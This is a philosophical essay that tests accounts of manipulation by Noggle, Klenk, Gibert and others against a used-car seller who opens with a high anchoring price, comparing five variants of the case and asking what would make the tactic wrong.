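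Many innocent influences are also non-rational. Graphic pictures of what smoking does may influence a smoker without telling him anything new. Asking a bully to imagine being bullied works partly through feeling. People dress up for job interviews, although one good suit is poor evidence of what they are usually like. The encyclopedia uses examples like these to argue that non-rational influence is too broad a category to define manipulation.

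One repair is to count fitting emotions as rational. Fear is a reasonable response to lung cancer, as sympathy is to someone else's pain, so the pictures and the moral appeal no longer seem to go around reason. According to the encyclopedia, this repair is inadequate because we still have to sort manipulative appeals to emotion from the rest. Anchoring avoids that difficulty, because nobody thinks that drifting toward the number on a wheel of fortune is a fitting response to anything. However broadly we define reason, the excess movement in case B falls outside it. The suit is a harder case for the critic of anchoring, since an interviewer who is impressed by it makes a small mistake much like the buyer's.

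Jason Hanna (2015) adds a requirement that helps with the suit example. He suggests that manipulation, or at least one type of it, is the intentional use of non-rational means that "affect the target's deliberation for the worse". Where interviewers expect a suit, a candidate in a T-shirt may look careless when he isn't, so a suit can keep them from misjudging him.

An anchor could occasionally do the same. If the buyer's brother has just told her about a car he once bought for $3,000, and this has lowered her estimate below what her own information supports, a high opening price might raise it again. A seller who opened high for that purpose would not meet Hanna's condition. In case B nothing needs correcting, because the buyer arrives with a sensible estimate of $8,000. She then moves away from it because of a number that carries almost no information about the car.

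It seems better to judge the buyer's deliberation by how she reached her estimate than by the estimate's accuracy alone. The seller's number would have raised her estimate in much the same way if the engine had been about to fail. Someone might object that her deliberation got better, not worse, if the car is really worth $9,000, since $8,900 is closer to that than $8,000 was. "Worse" does need a standard, and according to the encyclopedia, accounts of this family seldom specify which kind of reasons they mean. Hanna judges faulty states of mind by objective standards. But if accuracy is the only standard, whether the seller manipulated her depends on the car's true value, which he may not know.

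Hanna's condition fits case D surprisingly badly. If a rival really had offered $11,000, the buyer would be sensible to value the car more highly. The lie gives her a false premise, but she reasons well from it, so the seller has not obviously used a non-rational means on her. This doesn't refute Hanna, who allows that he may be describing only one type of manipulation. Susser and colleagues' account covers the case because they treat deception as one way of influencing someone covertly.

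### Announcing the tactic

Susser and colleagues would not call case E manipulation, because the seller announces the tactic. They argue that once a person knows someone is trying to influence her, that knowledge becomes an ordinary part of how she decides. She can reflect on the influence and allow for it, and the decision is her own.

Anchoring is an awkward case for this argument. To allow for the influence, the buyer needs to know roughly how far it has moved her estimate, and she can't learn that from the announcement. Suppose she hears the announcement and lowers her estimate from $8,900 to $8,400. The remaining $400 is an error she tried and failed to correct. In this respect she is worse off than the target of an open guilt trip, who can at least feel the guilt and argue with it. The buyer feels nothing unusual and thinks the car is worth $8,400.

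Owning a decision also may not rule out manipulation. In *Autonomy and online manipulation*, Klenk and Hancock (2019) reply to Susser and colleagues' general argument by claiming that a person can be fully autonomous and still be successfully manipulated. If they are right, the buyer in case E might have made the decision her own and still have been manipulated.

A defender of the hidden-influence view could say that part of the influence in case E remains hidden, because the buyer knows about the tactic but can't detect it at work. Jongepier and Klenk mention a distinction that would support this reply, between knowing about an influence in a detached way and being aware of it while absorbed in a date or a screen. But Susser and colleagues make the attempt at covertness central to their account, and this seller hasn't tried to hide the influence.

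Disclosure does change a lot. The buyer can list reasons why the price is too high, or ask her brother for his estimate without telling him the seller's figure. She couldn't have known to do either in case B. But if her estimate still ends up too high, the seller has intentionally used a non-rational means that made her deliberation worse, and Hanna's condition still applies, though to a smaller distortion. If disclosure alone kept anchoring from being manipulative, a seller could announce the tactic to every customer and keep using it, and the customers who didn't know how to use the information would benefit least.

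### Some number has to come first

The seller may still argue that any opening price would have influenced the buyer's estimate. Most of this objection can be answered with the example of Jones in the crowded subway car, since the seller did not have to ask $12,000 instead of $9,000, or speak first at all.

But the encyclopedia concludes from the example only that inevitability does not *by itself* make the deliberate use of non-rational influence legitimate, which leaves open that something else might. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who introduced the idea of nudges, argue that people who can't help influencing others' choices might as well steer them toward what is good for them. The seller can claim that he can't help influencing the buyer, but not that he is doing it for the buyer's good, because he is steering the buyer toward paying him more.

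There is a better version of his argument. Buyers expect inflated prices, so a price with no inflation in it misleads them too. Suppose that he sincerely thinks the car is worth $8,000 and asks exactly that. The buyer in the earlier calculation allows for $3,000 of inflation, so she takes his price as a sign that the car is worth $5,000, and gives that sign a weight of 0.2. Her estimate falls to

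$8,000 + 0.2 × ($5,000 − $8,000) = $7,400

although there is nothing wrong with the car. To convey what he actually believes, he would have to ask $11,000.

This is a respectable reason for opening high, and it doesn't depend on exploiting anyone's bias. The $11,000 might still pull her estimate up a little, but that influence is unavoidable, like the jostling in a full carriage. The reason only justifies asking up to $11,000, though. If the seller asks $12,000 because he knows the extra thousand will raise her estimate further, he can't claim that the added influence is unavoidable.

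### The five cases compared

The entries for case C assume that the stray number affects the buyer at all.

| Case | Strict bypassing | Hidden influence | Hidden intention | Non-rational means that worsen deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: simple hope | No | No, since he doesn't intend the pull | No | No, since he doesn't intend the pull |
| B: chosen for its pull | No | Yes | Disputed: he conceals an aim but doesn't feign one | Yes |
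| C: unrelated "12,000" | Nearly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| D: invented rival bid | No | Yes, through deception | Yes | Unclear, since she reasons soundly from a lie |
| E: tactic announced | No | No, though she can't see how far it moves her | No | Yes, if some pull survives |

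## Whether the bargainer's aim makes it manipulation

The sellers in cases A and B differ only in their reasons for asking $12,000. An account of manipulation can therefore distinguish them only by what each seller is trying to do or fails to care about. Many accounts do this, and several develop or respond to a single paper from 1996.

### Leading the buyer astray

Robert Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* opens with the observation that people who would never assault or rob anyone often manipulate their friends and relatives. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, reconstructs the view Noggle defends. Noggle compares a person's beliefs, desires and emotions to levers that someone else can operate. In his view, beliefs should be true and relevant to the situation, desires should match what the person thinks she has reason to do, and emotions should draw her attention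 to what matters most. A manipulator tries to move one of these levers away from its proper setting.

For Noggle, the proper setting is whatever the manipulator thinks is right for the other person. He found an objective standard unpromising because reasonable people disagree about whether, for example, a slight calls for anger or just annoyance. He also rejected the target's own standard, because people don't know each other's ideals well enough and so could never tell whether they were manipulating anyone.

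Suppose the seller in case B thinks the car is worth about $8,000. He asks $12,000 so that the buyer will value it at closer to $9,000, which he believes is too high. He manipulates her because he is trying to give her a belief he thinks is false. The seller in case A isn't trying to influence her estimate. In case D, the seller tries to make her believe in a bid that doesn't exist, and Noggle counts lying as manipulation.

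In the 2025 book *Manipulation*, Noggle argues that all ordinary manipulation works by inducing mistakes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this Mistake Account is meant to cover both trickery and pressure. Trickery gives someone a faulty belief or emotion, while pressure gets her to act against her own better judgment.

Pressure matters in haggling because the buyer may raise her counteroffer just to avoid seeming rude. Suppose she believes $7,000 is the right figure but offers $8,500. If she thinks she is being weak as she does so, she makes the kind of mistake Noggle has in mind. But she may not have made a mistake if she has decided that avoiding an awkward scene is worth the risk of paying more.

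The encyclopedia summarises the Mistake Account as the view that manipulation is influence that works by inducing a mistake. Taken literally, this would include case A, since the hopeful seller's number also raises the buyer's estimate more than it should. The account can exclude him only if it keeps the 1996 requirement that the influencer is trying to lead the other person astray.

### A mistake or only a high price

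The seller in case B could say that he never wanted the buyer to make a mistake. He wanted $9,000, and he would have been just as pleased if she had kept a sound estimate and paid that much out of impatience. Klenk, in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, turns this into a general objection to Noggle's 1996 view. He argues that manipulators care about what people do, and that any faulty thinking is a side effect. For example, a cafeteria manager who puts healthy food where students will notice it wants them to eat salad and has no wish for them to choose badly.

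But something can be part of a plan without being its goal. A burglar who breaks a window to get in does so on purpose, even though he would have been happy to find it open. The seller in case B chose his number to get a better price by inflating the buyer's estimate, so the number fails if her estimate doesn't move.

A seller who has read about anchoring might ask $12,000 only because he hopes to get it. He foresees that the number will influence the buyer's estimate and doesn't mind, but for him this is a side effect. He would still ask $12,000 if he learned that this buyer was immune to anchoring. That distinguishes him from the seller in case B, who would lose his reason for choosing that number and would probably pick another.

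Most real sellers have mixed motives. A seller who asks $12,000, partly to leave room to come down, might have asked $11,000 from a buyer immune to anchoring. In that case, only the extra $1,000 is meant to influence the actual buyer's judgment.

It is less clear how much a seller has to understand. Klenk points out that Noggle's 1996 view doesn't settle whether a manipulator must want the other person's state of mind to be faulty, or only want her to have a state of mind that happens to be faulty. A seller who has only heard that high opening offers fetch more money may never have thought about the buyer's estimate, and if so, he can hardly be trying to distort it. The seller in case B knows how his opening number affects the buyer's estimate and that $8,900 is more than the car is worth, so he is trying to make the buyer believe something he knows is wrong.

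### Bad reasons, and influence that ignores reasons

Claudia Mills proposed in 1995 that a manipulator offers bad reasons disguised as good ones, knowing that they are bad. Case D fits this exactly. Whether case B fits depends on how the number affects the buyer. If she takes the asking price as the seller's honest opinion of the car, he has given her a bad reason that looks like a good one. If the number only makes $8,000 sound small, he hasn't given her a reason.

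Barnhill, in *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, objects to Mills with the example of a homeowner who bakes cookies before an open house because the smell makes visitors more inclined to make an offer. Barnhill thinks this is manipulation, although the owner hasn't presented the smell as an argument for buying the house. A bakery that puts fresh cookies by an open window isn't manipulating passersby, since a good smell is an acceptable reason to want a cookie. An opening price lies somewhere between these two cases. Unlike the smell, which is no evidence about the house, the price is weak evidence about the car, but it influences the buyer more than that evidence warrants.

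Gorin's *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (2014) describes a case even closer to anchoring. A ninety-year-old patient wants an expensive treatment that her doctor considers futile and has already decided not to give her. To avoid hurting her, he tells her that 10% of patients don't survive it, rather than that 90% do. She finds this too risky and turns the treatment down.

The doctor said nothing false and only exploited an existing flaw in his patient's reasoning. Gorin still thinks the doctor manipulated her, because her own values supported having the treatment and his wording led her to refuse it. The seller in case B also says nothing false, exploits an existing flaw and leads the buyer to a figure that her own information doesn't support. Few buyers trust a car seller the way a patient trusts her doctor. That probably makes the doctor's conduct worse, but it doesn't make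 it a different kind of influence.

Gorin objects to both Mills and Noggle that someone who cares only about what works will use good reasons whenever they work best. He imagines a man who spends two months giving a friend sensible advice so that she will believe an outrageous lie, but who has to leave the country before he can tell it. All the advice was good and her trust was reasonable, yet Gorin thinks the man was manipulating her throughout. Belohrad argues in *The Nature and Moral Status of Manipulation* that Noggle's theory can survive this challenge.

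The encyclopedia quotes Gorin's own 2018 definition of manipulation as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons, whether or not it damages the target's reasoning. In case B, the seller would ask $12,000 whether or not anything about the car supported that figure, so his influence fails to track reasons and he knows it. The same is true of the invented bid. The price in case A may have just as little to do with the car's value, but the hopeful seller didn't choose it knowing that.

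Massimo Renzo (2025) thinks that a manipulator turns a person's agency against itself by using her ability to act on reasons to make her respond to them badly. She then either does the wrong thing or does the right thing for the wrong reason. This account describes case B better than the idea of bypassing reason does, because the seller's number can only influence a buyer who thinks about the price.

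It is less obvious how the buyer in case B responds badly to her reasons. If she pays $9,000 for a car she would have bought at $10,000, she had good reason to buy it. But she also had reason to pay as little as she could, which is why she was haggling. If the anchor makes her give up $1,000 she could have kept, she has responded badly to that second reason. In case D, the invented bid leads to the same failure by giving her a false fact to reason from.

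### Self-interest and weakness

Barnhill accepts most of Noggle's 1996 view but narrows it. She thinks manipulation has to succeed, so a buyer who ignores the $12,000 has faced only attempted manipulation. She also excludes simple lying, which rules out case D. She admits this exclusion may look ad hoc, but suggests that lying is distinctive and common enough to have its own name.

Barnhill's main addition concerns self-interest. To be manipulated, the target must fall short of the ideals in a way that is typically bad for the target, or likely to be in the circumstances. This excludes cases like that of an adviser who tells a president that some terrible policies will get him re-elected. The adviser makes the president more selfish than the adviser thinks a president should be, but Barnhill sees this as giving the president information and advice about his own interests, not as manipulation.

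Barnhill's self-interest condition concerns the kind of error the buyer makes rather than the deal as a whole, so it can apply in case B even though she gains from any price below her limit. Overestimating a car's value while haggling typically costs the buyer money. The error might sometimes help her, for example by preventing a counteroffer so low that the seller would have ended the talks. The condition still applies, because that kind of error is bad for buyers in general.

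Joel Rudinow gave one of the earliest definitions of manipulation in 1978. According to the encyclopedia, he concluded that a manipulator uses deception or plays on a supposed weakness. Case D qualifies because it involves deception. Case B qualifies only if the tendency to anchor is a weakness. That may sound odd, since nearly everyone has this tendency, including the estate agents who had inspected the house they were valuing.

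A contextual weakness, in Barnhill's sense, is a trait that normally serves a person well but harms her in a particular setting. Paying attention to the prices other people mention is usually sensible, since they often know something. This habit becomes a weakness when the other person picks a price to exploit it. Rudinow also speaks of a *supposed* weakness, so it matters whether the seller believes the buyer has one. The seller in case A has no such belief.

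On this view, manipulation doesn't have to be secret. In Rudinow's main example, which Barnhill retells, a wife seduces her husband to keep him from his weekly poker game and admits it as soon as he accuses her. If that is manipulation, the seller in case E can still be manipulative even though he announces his tactic.

### The seller who doesn't care

On Klenk's own account, a manipulator uses whatever works, without caring whether it helps the other person see the reasons for doing something, as a persuader would. He uses good reasons when they work best, but not because they are good. Klenk calls this negligence and compares it to bullshit in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, which is talk that shows no regard for whether it is true.

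According to Klenk, an influencer avoids manipulation only if he would have chosen a different method had this one not revealed reasons to the other person, and the method does reveal reasons. The seller in case B fails the first condition because he chose $12,000 without caring whether the buyer could learn anything about the car from it. The liar in case D fails the second because there is no rival bid to reveal.

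Case A is harder. The hopeful seller would probably have asked $12,000 even if someone had explained that the price gave the buyer no reason to think more highly of the car, which looks like negligence. Klenk also allows that people can manipulate unintentionally when they sulk or charm because they are consumed by getting what they want.

One defence of the hopeful seller is that his asking price also tells the buyer his terms, which she needs to know. If he is only stating his terms, he isn't choosing a method of changing her mind about the car's value, so he can't be negligent in choosing one. But if he added that the car was worth every penny of $12,000, with no idea whether it was, he would be pressing the figure on her as a reason to pay more without caring whether it was one. On Klenk's account, this version of case A is plausibly manipulation, even though the seller has never heard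 of anchoring.

The account covers much ordinary selling. A seller who shows the buyer a genuine service history only because it closes sales may also be manipulating her, if he would just as readily have used something irrelevant. Klenk accepts a similar result for a politician who wins votes with good arguments about the environment but doesn't care about it. His requirement that a method actually reveal reasons is also stricter than requiring the seller to care about revealing them. Read literally, it would make a conscientious seller manipulative if he showed the buyer a mechanic's report that turned out to be wrong.

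Klenk can define manipulation this broadly because he doesn't think it is always wrong. On his view, lovers manipulate each other harmlessly, and parents manipulate small children all the time. Whether manipulation is wrong depends on whether the norms of the situation require persuasion. Calling the seller in case B a manipulator is therefore at most a mild criticism.

### Identical offers and different intentions

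Lying is the usual example given in reply to the objection that two offers nobody could tell apart can't be different kinds of act. Suppose two sellers each say that their car has never been in an accident, and both are wrong. One believes what he says, while the other has hidden the repair bills. Only the second seller is lying, although recordings of the two conversations would show no difference.

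Werner thinks the parallel with lying is weaker than it looks. A liar contradicts his own beliefs, so he can avoid lying by saying only what he believes. Noggle's manipulator departs from what he thinks would be ideal for someone else, which is much harder to specify. This is a serious problem when the influence works through fear or guilt, because people disagree about how much of either is appropriate. It is less serious for the car sale, because the buyer's estimate should fit the evidence about the car, and the seller knows that as well as she does.

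The parallel with lying shows that a private thought can make two acts that look the same different in kind, so the objection can't succeed just by pointing out that the offers look the same. The parallel doesn't prove that A and B differ in this way, because a liar asserts something he believes is false, while the seller in case B asserts nothing about the car's value.

Werner's more damaging criticism is that Noggle's 1996 standard favours people with self-serving beliefs. He imagines Egon, who is convinced that other people are in their ideal condition when their beliefs and feelings serve his interests. Egon lies, threatens and plays on emotions, but he never tries to move anyone away from what he considers ideal for them. By Noggle's standard, he never manipulates anyone. Werner finds this backwards, since self-absorption seems typical of manipulators.

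A much less extreme seller raises the same problem. Owners can easily convince themselves that their cars are worth more than they are. Suppose the seller in case B believes his is worth $12,000. If his anchor raises the buyer's estimate from $8,000 to $8,900, it brings her closer to what he thinks is the truth. Noggle's 1996 standard then seems to clear him of manipulation, although he has used the same trick on her and she loses the same amount of money.

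Noggle could answer that standards apply to how people form beliefs as well as to which beliefs they hold. Even the deluded seller knows that an anchor's pull isn't evidence, so he knows he is leading the buyer to what he believes is the right figure in the wrong way. Werner sees such standards in Noggle's later work but doubts that the account can stay simple once it includes them. This answer counts the deluded seller as a manipulator, along with a seller who uses a high price to correct a buyer's real undervaluation of the car, whom Hanna's condition would excuse.

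An objective standard would avoid the Egon case. But according to Werner, it would imply that one person can manipulate another by moving her toward a view that both, after careful thought, sincerely consider right. He favours some combination of standards that also requires the influencer to make a real effort to understand the other person's situation and interests.

Werner also describes the opposite error. Egon sometimes feels brief sympathy for someone and treats her honestly, against his own principles. Because he thinks his honesty leads her away from her ideal condition, it counts as manipulation by Noggle's standard. By the same standard, a seller would be a manipulator if he believed buyers should stay ignorant but handed over the full service history out of professional habit.

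Even if intention decides the matter, other people can rarely see it. Noggle accepted this in 1996 and concluded that people would have to examine their own motives. In 2018 he suggested judging individuals by what they themselves believed, and using objective standards for questions of public policy. That division suits anchoring fairly well. We might blame the seller in case B and not the one in case A, but a rule about opening prices would have to consider how they affect buyers. Werner worries that this division would leave ethics and policy with two unconnected ideas of manipulation.

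### Manipulation by degrees

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to look for a definition of manipulation. Felicia Ackerman argued in 1995 that manipulation involves many features, such as shrewdness, ulterior motives and subtlety, but that none of them is necessary or sufficient. Barnhill finds this view tempting, though she offers an account of her own.

Cohen (2025) says in *An Elusive Concept* that philosophy lacks a wide theory of manipulation, and he offers a more developed version of Ackerman's approach. According to the encyclopedia, he thinks that seeing an influence as manipulation means seeing it as operating a person like a mechanism. How well that image fits depends on six features, most of which come in degrees, so there is no sharp line between manipulation and other influence. De Marco and Davies, in *Journal of Practical Ethics new content alert*, announced a published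 debate between Cohen and Noggle for September 2026.

Cohen's first feature is an intention to influence someone in this mechanical way. Case B has it to a high degree, because the seller names a number expecting it to push up the buyer's estimate. Another feature is getting into someone's head, which the seller does by changing the buyer's view of the price rather than her options. But he does this less intimately than someone who has studied her fears. He exploits a psychological vulnerability, though she shares it with almost everyone and it is milder than grief or loneliness.

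The influence is only partly transparent, since the buyer hears the number but can't tell how much it has affected her. It may also lead her to pay several hundred dollars more, which she wouldn't want. This harm is limited, and she may still be glad to have the car.

The last feature is how far the influence departs from what people expect in the situation. This favors the seller, because buyers of used cars expect high opening prices. But they may not expect someone to choose the price for its effect on their judgment, so a critic and a defender of hard bargaining could score this feature quite differently. Case B is fairly manipulative if the buyer expects only a high price, and less so if she also expects attempts to influence her judgment, though the other features still count against the seller.

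Case A scores low because the hopeful seller doesn't mean to operate the buyer like a machine or exploit her, although his number has the same unwanted effect. The football crowd in case C would score higher than case B if it worked, because nobody expects small talk to be a pricing tactic. In case D, the buyer reasons about the supposed rival bid, so the comparison to a machine fits less well. But the lie is hidden, costs her money and gives the seller control over one of the facts she reasons from, so case D scores somewhere in the middle or above.

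The table assumes that the seller in case B thinks the car is worth about $8,000 and that his anchor works.

| Account | A: simple hope | B: chosen for its pull | D: invented rival bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noggle's 1996 view | No | Yes | Yes |
| Noggle's Mistake Account | No, if manipulation requires an attempt | Yes | Yes |
| Mills | No | Only if the buyer takes the price as a reason | Yes |
| Gorin | No | Yes | Yes |
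| Renzo | No | Yes, if overpaying counts as falling short | Yes |
| Barnhill | No | Yes | No, since she excludes simple lying |
| Rudinow | No | Yes, if anchoring is a weakness | Yes, as deception |
| Klenk | Disputed: he may only be stating his terms | Yes | Yes |
| Cohen | To a low degree | To a fairly high degree, depending on what buyers expect | To a middling degree or more |

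## What would make the tactic wrong

On most accounts, the seller in case B is a manipulator, but manipulation is not always wrong, so his critic still has to say what he does wrong. Sunstein (2025), in *Evaluating Manipulation*, gives a Kantian answer and a welfarist one. The Kantian objection is that manipulation deprives people of agency, insults their dignity and fails to respect their autonomy. The welfarist objection, which concerns how well people's lives go, is that manipulation displaces the choices of the people whose lives are directly at stake. Other philosophers look for a violated right or an unfair price.

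To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that the buyer pays $8,900, which is what she thinks the car is worth after hearing the $12,000.

### A choice she still makes

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out Sarah Buss's (2005) argument against the common view that manipulation is wrong because it undermines autonomy, meaning a person's ability to run her life by her own decisions. Buss thinks autonomy has little to do with it, because a manipulator usually leaves his target to make her own choice, and his plan depends on her making it. She also denies that an autonomous person would rationally refuse all manipulative influence. Courtship involves a good deal of it, and few people would want to fall in love without any.

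The first part of her argument fits case B well. The buyer decides whether to make a counteroffer and whether to sign, and can leave at any time.

The encyclopedia replies to Buss that a person can choose freely, with her values and reasoning powers intact, while a false belief makes it harder for her to achieve her own goals. The buyer wants to get a car this week and spend as little as she can on it. Her inflated estimate leads her to counter at $8,500, when $7,500 would have served her better.

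The comparison with courtship is also weaker here. Someone in love may later be glad of the candlelight, but it is hard to imagine the buyer being glad that the seller anchored her. She might tolerate it in exchange for the freedom to open absurdly low herself, but that would be a reason to accept the rules of haggling, not a benefit of being influenced.

So the buyer in case B does lose some autonomy, though only a little, and she could have limited the loss by looking up prices. But the buyer in case A suffers the same loss, as would a buyer whose brother misremembered what such cars cost. Autonomy helps explain what the buyer loses, but a critic who blames the seller in case B and not the one in case A must also point to how the seller in case B caused the loss.

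### Reasons as levers

Kant held that we must not treat people merely as means. Buyers and sellers use each other to get cars or money, which is unobjectionable as long as each treats the other as someone who can make up her own mind. Claudia Mills explains that a manipulator fails to do this because he treats reasons as tools for causing behavior, and for him "a bad reason can work as well as, or better than, a good one".

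The seller in case B would have replaced the $12,000 with any number that moved the buyer's estimate further. He is steering her judgment instead of informing it, even if the number gives her no reason to change her estimate.

Taken strictly, this objection would condemn far too much. The encyclopedia warns that Kant's view of rational agency is so intellectual that it might rule out every appeal to emotion. A seller who offers a test drive, hoping that the buyer will fall in love with the car, is appealing to emotion too. In his defence, she also learns from the drive whether she would enjoy owning it.

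Renzo's version avoids some of this difficulty because it doesn't require people to reason coldly. For him, turning a person's agency against itself is a special way of using her as a means, because her own reasoning serves the manipulator's ends. In case B, the buyer might think hard about her budget, compare the car with others and work out a sensible counteroffer. But if she starts from an inflated estimate, her careful reasoning helps the seller get his price.

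A seller who shows her an honest service history is also counting on her reasoning to get him a sale, but the history helps her judge the car. The anchor helps him only if she judges the car less accurately. Renzo's explanation therefore still depends on counting overpayment as a bad response to her reasons.

This explanation does distinguish the two sellers. The hopeful seller in case A wants the buyer's money just as much, but his plan doesn't require her to misjudge the car. If case B involves a wrong beyond the lost money, this explanation probably describes it best. The wrong may still be minor, since a stranger who nudges someone's estimate of a car's value takes control of very little of that person's life.

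### The missing $700

The most obvious complaint is that the counterpart loses money. Posner (2016), in *The Law, Economics, and Psychology of Manipulation*, describes the manipulator as transferring wealth from the victim to himself without explicit fraud or coercion. He argues that the law should offer no remedy for harmless manipulation, just as it offers none for harmless fraud.

In the earlier calculation, $700 of the rise in the buyer's estimate was error. If the price follows her estimate, she loses that $700 by paying $8,900 instead of $8,200. She would lose more if the seller's number contained even less information, as it probably does in case B. If she sees through the anchor and pays $8,200, she has nothing to recover under Posner's approach.

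Whether she was harmed depends on the comparison. She is $1,100 better off than if she had gone home without the car, because she would have paid up to $10,000, but $700 worse off than if she had weighed the offer properly. The second comparison seems the right one for judging the anchor, since the seller wanted to sell and would have taken $8,200.

Even so, the loss doesn't show that he wronged her. A patient seller might have got the same $700 by repeating "$8,900" until she gave in, and the hopeful seller in case A gets it without trying to influence her estimate. Bargaining over a price always leaves one side with less than it might have had, so the critic needs to explain why getting the money through this tactic is objectionable.

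A welfarist who only adds up gains and losses has an even weaker complaint about a single sale. The buyer's $700 goes to the seller, who may need it more than she does. The tactic reduces their combined gain if it makes the talks drag on or collapse. If the sale goes through quickly, there may be no overall loss, although the total over many sales could be different.

Harm also doesn't seem necessary for a legitimate complaint. Klenk (2022), in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, imagines a version of *Othello* in which Desdemona really has been unfaithful. Othello's belief is true, but he can still object to how Iago led him to it. Similarly, suppose the car turns out to have a new gearbox that neither party knew about, and is worth the full $8,900. The buyer hasn't paid more than the car is worth, but she might still resent how the seller influenced her judgment.

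Noggle's 2025 account connects the two complaints by holding that manipulation is bad because the mistake it induces is bad. This explains why a $700 error is worse than a $7 one. It explains less well why the buyer would be angry with the seller rather than with herself. If she had misread a price guide and overpaid by $700, the mistake would have been just as expensive, but nobody would have done anything to her. The encyclopedia raises a similar worry, that an account based on mistakes may not capture why people experience manipulation as a violation.

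### Which right could she name?

Sophie Gibert, in *The Wrong of Wrongful Manipulation* (2023), thinks that the search for a special wrong in manipulation is misguided. On her Reductive View, manipulation is wrong only when, and because, it infringes some other right of the target's. She means rights against interference. In her summary on Soziopolis, a German social-science site, she acknowledges that people sometimes call these "autonomy rights", but she distinguishes them from any right against being prevented from acting autonomously.

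*Manipulation in Work and Play* (Parmer, 2024) recounts one of Gibert's examples, which is close to case B. A saleswoman shows a customer the suits first and the sweaters and ties afterwards. The price of the suits anchors him, and he pays more for a sweater than he would have if he had seen the sweaters first. Gibert thinks the saleswoman does nothing wrong, not even a minor wrong that other considerations outweigh, even though she has made his reasoning worse.

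If that is right, it is not enough for the car buyer to show that the anchor distorted her judgment. She needs to name a right:

- Her property rights don't help, because she agreed to hand over the money.
- The seller hasn't invaded her privacy. He might have done so if he had read her messages to find out how badly she needed a car.
- He hasn't lied to her. The seller in case D has, so Gibert can easily explain what is wrong with the invented bid.

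Gibert's best candidate is a right not to be misled, which she uses in another example. Molly and Sue both like Tom, who is short. Molly tells him, truthfully, that Sue has only dated tall men, hoping he will wrongly conclude that Sue isn't interested. Gibert says Molly infringes Tom's right not to be misled.

The car buyer could make the same complaint if she took $12,000 as the seller's honest opinion of the car's value and he meant her to. The complaint is weaker if she knows that sellers inflate their prices, and it hardly applies if the number merely makes $8,000 sound small. In that case she ends up with a bad estimate, but not because he suggested anything false. Likewise, the suits in the clothes shop do cost what their labels say. Gibert's view could therefore imply different verdicts on case B depending on how the anchor works, which neither party knows.

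Parmer objects that Gibert has no general theory of these rights. She appeals to a right not to be misled when an example needs one, but denies that people have a right against manipulation as such. Parmer doubts that any theory could justify accepting the first right and rejecting the second, because misleading someone and manipulating them are so similar. According to the encyclopedia, Gibert's view must meet a similar test: every clearly wrongful case must infringe some right, and we need independent grounds for thinking that the right exists.

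Parmer also points out that people often complain about manipulation. If Gibert is right, they are always complaining about something else, and she needs to explain why they so often misdescribe it. On her view, a car buyer who says "he played me" would have to find another grievance or drop the complaint.

Renzo has also criticised Gibert's view, and his own account suggests that the buyer could object that the seller used her reasoning against her, without naming any further right. Klenk's 2022 account is also compatible with this objection. He thinks that behaviour is manipulated when an injustice explains it in the right way, but he allows that the injustice can be small and can be the manipulator's carelessness about giving reasons. Gibert could fairly ask why anyone has a claim to such care from a person selling a car. The answer may well depend on what buyers and sellers can expect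 from each other.

### Paying too much and still gaining

Even if the seller hasn't manipulated anyone, they could still be exploiting the buyer, which means taking unfair advantage of them. To say when the advantage is unfair, we need a standard for what counts as a fair price.

In *Exploitation* (1996), the philosopher Alan Wertheimer judges whether a price is fair by comparing it with the price that a hypothetical competitive market would produce, where informed people deal freely and nobody profits from another's particular weakness or emergency. If a tug captain finds a ship sinking and demands a fortune for a tow, the crew gain by paying, but they pay far more than they would if several tugs were competing for the job.

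Suppose cars like this one sell for $8,000 in such a market. At $8,900, the buyer pays $900 too much by Wertheimer's standard, but she still gains $1,100 because her limit was $10,000. The seller therefore can't answer the charge of unfairness by pointing out that the buyer gained.

The $900 of unfairness differs from the $700 of harm because they have different baselines. Harm is measured against what she would have paid if she had weighed the offer properly, and exploitation against what the car would fetch in a competitive market. Manipulation and exploitation can occur separately. If the anchor raises the price from $7,400 to $8,000, the seller has manipulated her into paying a fair price, so she has no complaint under Wertheimer's standard. If he notices that she needs a car this week and refuses to go below $9,900, he may be exploiting her without impairing her judgment.

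The standard is harder to apply to used cars than to bread because each car has its own history, and similar ones might sell for anything from $7,500 to $8,500. A price of $8,900 is $400 above that range, so it is mildly unfair.

Another puzzle, which Wertheimer took seriously, is how exploitation can be wrong when refusing to deal would be permissible. The seller had no duty to sell this buyer a car. If he had kept it, she would have been $1,100 worse off and would have had no grounds for complaint. It seems odd that he could wrong her through a sale that she agrees to and that leaves her better off.

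One answer is that being free not to deal doesn't make every way of dealing acceptable. A landlord doesn't have to rent out his spare room, but if he does, he can't do it on degrading terms. The seller also never planned to keep the car, and he could have sold it for $8,200, which was still $1,200 above his limit. So the puzzle makes exploitation look less serious than theft, but it doesn't show that exploitation is harmless or fair.

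It also depends on the deal leaving the buyer better off, which an anchor can prevent. In the earlier example, the $12,000 anchor pushed her limit above $10,000, and she bought at $10,200. She paid $2,200 more than the market price and ended up $200 worse off than if she had bought nothing, judged by the $10,000 limit she would have kept if she had reflected without the anchor. The seller can no longer say that they both gained. He can say only that she agreed, and without the anchor she would have refused that price.

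The evidence that anchors shift people's limits is mixed, so they may not do it often. But the seller in case B doesn't know the buyer's limit, and he can't tell whether his anchor is changing it. Marcia Baron argues that manipulation can combine an aim of getting one's way with recklessness about the means. That describes him fairly well if he assumes that any price she accepts must be good for her.

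### Cancelled or outweighed

Suppose the tactic is presumptively wrong, meaning wrong unless something in the situation removes or overrides the wrongness. The encyclopedia describes an interrogator who manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing where she has hidden a bomb. Nearly everyone thinks this is permissible, but there are two ways to explain why.

If a man is justified in manipulating someone to find a bomb, one explanation is that the lives he saves outweigh the wrong of manipulating. He should then still use honest means if they would work just as quickly. Another explanation is that the situation cancels the wrong, so he has no moral reason to prefer honest means. Baron defends a view that allows for both. Misdirection in a football match is not wrong at all, because the game cancels any presumption against it. Where nothing cancels the presumption, manipulation is wrong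 to some extent, though a great enough benefit may still justify it.

Parmer makes the same distinction in terms of claims. Someone who breaks a promise in order to save many lives may owe an apology to the person he made it to, because that person still had a claim on him. A boxer owes his opponent no apology for a clean punch, because his opponent gave up his claim not to be punched by entering the ring.

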